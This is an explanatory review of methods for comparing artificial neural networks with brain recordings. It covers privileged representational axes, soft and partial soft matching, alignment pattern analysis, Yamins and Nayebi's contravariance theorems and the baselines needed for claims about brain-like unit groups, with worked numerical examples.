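A system has preferred, or "privileged", axes if its units tend to line up with certain directions instead of arbitrary mixtures of them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. We would expect none of this agreement if all rotations of the axes were equally likely.

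Khosla and colleagues also report that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active, the next stage needs less wiring, and the system generalises better under realistic biological constraints. These advantages could explain why brains and networks arrive at similar axes independently. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests the related hypothesis that such axes help networks perform their task because non-linear steps treat some directions differently from others.

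One way to measure agreement between axes is soft matching, which Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed for comparing individual units. It works even if the two systems have different numbers of units. For example, suppose two voxels and three units have these correlations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Voxel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

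Each voxel has half of the brain's total weight, and each unit has a third of the network's. The best plan pairs all of unit 1 with voxel 1, all of unit 3 with voxel 2, and half of unit 2 with each voxel. The score is the weighted average of the correlations, (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.6. Rotating the network's channels would change the individual correlations and usually the score.

Soft matching assigns every unit a partner, even if the unit is noise. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) let some units go unmatched. In the example, leaving out unit 2 raises the average to 0.75.

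Kapoor and colleagues compared ordinary and partial soft matching on two simulated networks. One contained all 100 units of a reference system plus 60 units of pure noise, and the other had 100 units, only 80 of which matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching gave the higher score to the second network (0.415 versus 0.339), but partial matching gave it to the first (0.715 versus 0.645). When they compared V1 to V3 in pairs of NSD participants, the voxels that partial matching discarded mostly had a low noise ceiling.

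Partial matching suits the search for unit groups because it allows a network and a brain to have only some units in common. But a researcher can nearly always raise the average match score by discarding more units, so the score means little without the fraction of units matched. Kapoor and colleagues set this fraction at the point where the mismatch between paired units starts to rise sharply. This works in their simulations, but real data may have no clear turning point.

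Even people's brains don't match each other one to one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-to-one matching is therefore too demanding for a network that has to match many individuals, while a linear map may be too flexible to distinguish the right mechanism from wrong ones. Comparing brains with each other shows how strict a measure can reasonably be.

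### When a network predicts a brain better than another brain does

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with the brains of ten people, who each watched more than 1,000 three-second videos in a scanner. For each of 19 visual regions, the researchers chose the layer of each network that matched best, then scored it on 102 new videos. As a standard for the networks, they also scored how well one person's region matched the same region in someone else.

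A score of 1 in this table means that the network did as well in linear prediction as another person's brain:

| Network | V1 | V4 | Fusiform face complex | LO1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, giant (predicts hidden parts of videos) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
| VGGT (infers 3D structure) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

One person's scan is a noisy predictor, whereas a network gives the same features every time, so the score of 1.33 doesn't mean that CLIP is more like a human LO1 (a region on the side of the visual cortex) than another human LO1 is. Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's scan from the average of the other nine, which cancels much of the noise and sets a much higher standard.

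RSA scores were further from the human standard. For the V-JEPA 2 model with the highest overall RSA score, regional scores ranged from 0.30 in the fusiform face complex to 0.86 in V6, a dorsal region. Its linear score in the face complex was 0.77, so its apparent similarity to the brain depends heavily on the measure.

For most brain regions, several networks effectively tied for the best score, despite large differences in design and training. Höfling and colleagues counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. With only ten participants, these intervals are fairly wide, so a tie can mean that the data are too limited to separate two networks.

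### Matching a region's relationships

Höfling and colleagues then added a test, called alignment pattern analysis, that can separate the tied networks. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and a layer that matches the region should show the same pattern of resemblance.

To get the pattern for V1, they compare one person's V1 with all 19 regions of another person's brain. Then they compare the network's layer with the same 19 regions and correlate the two lists of scores. Here is an invented example with four regions:

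| Compared with | A person's V1 | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| V4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Face region | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both layers score 0.5 on V1, so they tie in an ordinary comparison. Layer A's scores fall in the same proportions as the person's, so its pattern correlation is 1. Layer B matches the later regions slightly better than it matches V1, and its correlation is −0.95. Layer B may be useful for predicting V1, but it is a poor model of what distinguishes V1 from the rest of the visual cortex.

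The patterns were stable between people, with average correlations from 0.68 in V4 and V8 to 0.91 in V1 when the underlying scores came from RSA. Every network fell short of this human standard. The V-JEPA 2 models had some of the best ordinary scores but low pattern correlations in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be equivalent to the best on both tests, few networks qualified for most regions.

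They also compared the human patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. The correlation was 0.82 for V1 and 0.80 for V2, but only 0.06 for V4. It was above chance in six of the 19 regions. The anatomical evidence therefore supports the patterns mainly in early visual areas.

The comparison may also favour brains for reasons unrelated to computation. fMRI blurs the signals of neighbouring regions in everyone, and people tend to look at the same things in a video. Both could make human patterns resemble each other in ways that no network could reproduce from the videos alone. This might explain part of the gap between networks and brains, but not why networks with equal scores have different patterns.

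Alignment pattern analysis tests whether a network layer as a whole relates to the brain's regions in the right way. It can't show that individual units match the neurons or voxels of any region, because Höfling and colleagues reduce each layer to 5,919 random mixtures of its units before scoring it.

### The case for reading prediction as shared computation

Yamins and Nayebi argue that a good linear match can be evidence that units match. They start from the contravariance principle, which Yamins developed with Rosa Cao. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that succeed at a hard task are likely to be similar. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for simplified networks.

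The proof relies on the bend that ReLU puts in a unit's response where its input crosses zero. Suppose network 1 has a face unit, whose response bends where the face signal crosses zero. Network 2 has only units that mix faces and places, so their responses bend where a mixture crosses zero. Before the ReLU, each network's signals can be weighted sums of the other's. After it, no weighted sum of network 2's units can reproduce the face unit's bend. If the next layer uses that bend and the networks still match linearly there, network 2 must have a face unit too.

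The theorem gives a lower limit for the share of units that match:

share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of bends the layer needs to solve the task. If d is 768 and m is 500, at least 65% of the units must have a match. Another theorem shows that if the networks match at the end, their earlier layers must match as well.

Some evidence from real networks supports this. Thobani and colleagues found that copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from different random starts are close to a linear match before each layer's non-linear step, diverge after it, and converge again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi read the divergence as a sign that the networks use their non-linear steps, as the theorem requires.

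They also point out that networks with better task performance have tended to predict brains better, and that early, middle and late layers tend to match successive brain areas. They argue that, given this order, networks can't be predicting the brain merely because they have many features. But the layers could match brain areas in this order and still use different axes from the brain.

The theorems don't yet apply to brain scans. The first requires an exact or nearly exact linear match in two adjacent layers, but AlexNet's linear scores in Marvi and colleagues' comparison are around 0.2. Small errors can also grow at each backward step of the argument. If the squared error can quadruple each time, it can be 1,024 times as large after five steps. A voxel also averages the responses of many neurons, so it has no single bend to match.

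The theorem that works backwards also assumes minimal networks, which have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that brains may be close to minimal because redundancy wastes energy, but they leave this for future research. Many trained networks contain near-copies of the same unit, and the spatial penalties in topographic networks encourage such copies.

In vision transformers, the theory predicts preferred axes for the hidden units inside each layer, because a nonlinearity is applied to each unit separately. It doesn't predict them for the main stream of 768 channels, which carries information from one layer to the next. *Rosetta Neurons* found matches among hidden units. Studies of the main stream may find no shared units even if two transformers compute the same things.

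Researchers can't yet infer matching units from a linear score. Linear encoding gives the ventral and lateral streams the same score while SCA separates them, and networks with equal scores on one test get different scores on another. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks a loose match should lead to a strict one. Current data don't support this conclusion, but they don't refute the theorems either, since the networks may not meet the theorems' conditions.

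### The case for controlled and causal tests

Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whom Höfling and colleagues cite, object that researchers usually base claims about brain-like networks on correlations and seldom run rigorous causal tests. This is a serious problem with everyday photographs because so many of their features occur together.

For example, one system might sort photographs by whether they were taken outdoors, and another by whether the top half is bright and blue. On holiday photographs, the two would give nearly the same answers, and a linear model or RSA would find a strong match. Researchers could tell the two systems apart by using photographs of streets at night and rooms with blue ceilings, but not by adding more holiday photographs or scanning more people.

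A controlled test uses pictures that distinguish between possible explanations. Fang and colleagues, for example, showed food both in its usual setting and cut out on a white background. A causal test changes something inside a system and measures the effect. Researchers can do this in a network by lesioning it, but to support a claim about the brain, they also need evidence of what happens when they stimulate or disrupt the matching region.

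Höfling and colleagues agree with Yamins and Nayebi that hard tasks may limit the number of solutions, but they doubt that this explains today's scores. Brains and networks both learn from natural images with strong regularities, which could produce moderate scores even if the two solve tasks differently. They also cite recent evidence that better task performance no longer brings better brain alignment, which suggests that the newest networks solve tasks differently from brains.

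The disagreement is partly about what a model is for. A network that predicts a region's responses can help researchers choose which pictures to show in the next experiment, even if its units are unlike the region's. To claim that the network and the region work in the same way, researchers need a match that a network working differently would be unlikely to produce. The critics are right that ordinary linear and RSA scores don't meet this standard. The results on preferred axes are better evidence because a random rotation would destroy the match, but they are still correlations.

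### What a claim about unit groups needs

To show that a group of units matches a brain region, researchers need to compare its score with at least four baselines:

- **An untrained network:** Researchers find a group in the same way in a network with random weights. If it scores as well, the match doesn't come from learning.
- **Rotated features:** They rotate the layer's channels at random and search for the group again. If the score stays the same, the network's own units have no special role. The score has to be one that can detect rotation, such as SCA or soft matching, because a linear model of the whole layer would simply undo it.
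- **Shuffled groups:** They keep the sizes of the groups but assign units to them at random within each layer. If these groups score as well, the grouping adds nothing.
- **Other people's brains:** They score the same region in other people, using both single individuals and the group average. This shows how much of the region's response a network could be expected to match.

Several studies include some of these controls. Marvi and colleagues tested an untrained network, Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's channels, and Hod and colleagues compared their groups with random ones in lesion experiments. AlignedCut's comparison with brain regions includes none of the four.

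Suppose a study finds a group of 60 face units and gets these scores for its match with the FFA:

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| The group of face units | 0.50 |
| A group found the same way in an untrained network | 0.20 |
| A group found the same way after rotation | 0.48 |
| Random groups of 60 units, on average | 0.30 |
| Another person's FFA | 0.60 |

The group scores much higher than the untrained and random groups and fairly close to another person's FFA, so the network has learned something about faces that the FFA also represents. But the score hardly falls after rotation, which means that mixtures of the network's units match the FFA almost as well as the units themselves do. The network therefore need not store what it has learned in a separate group of units. Without the rotation result, the other four rows would look like strong evidence for face units that resemble the FFA.
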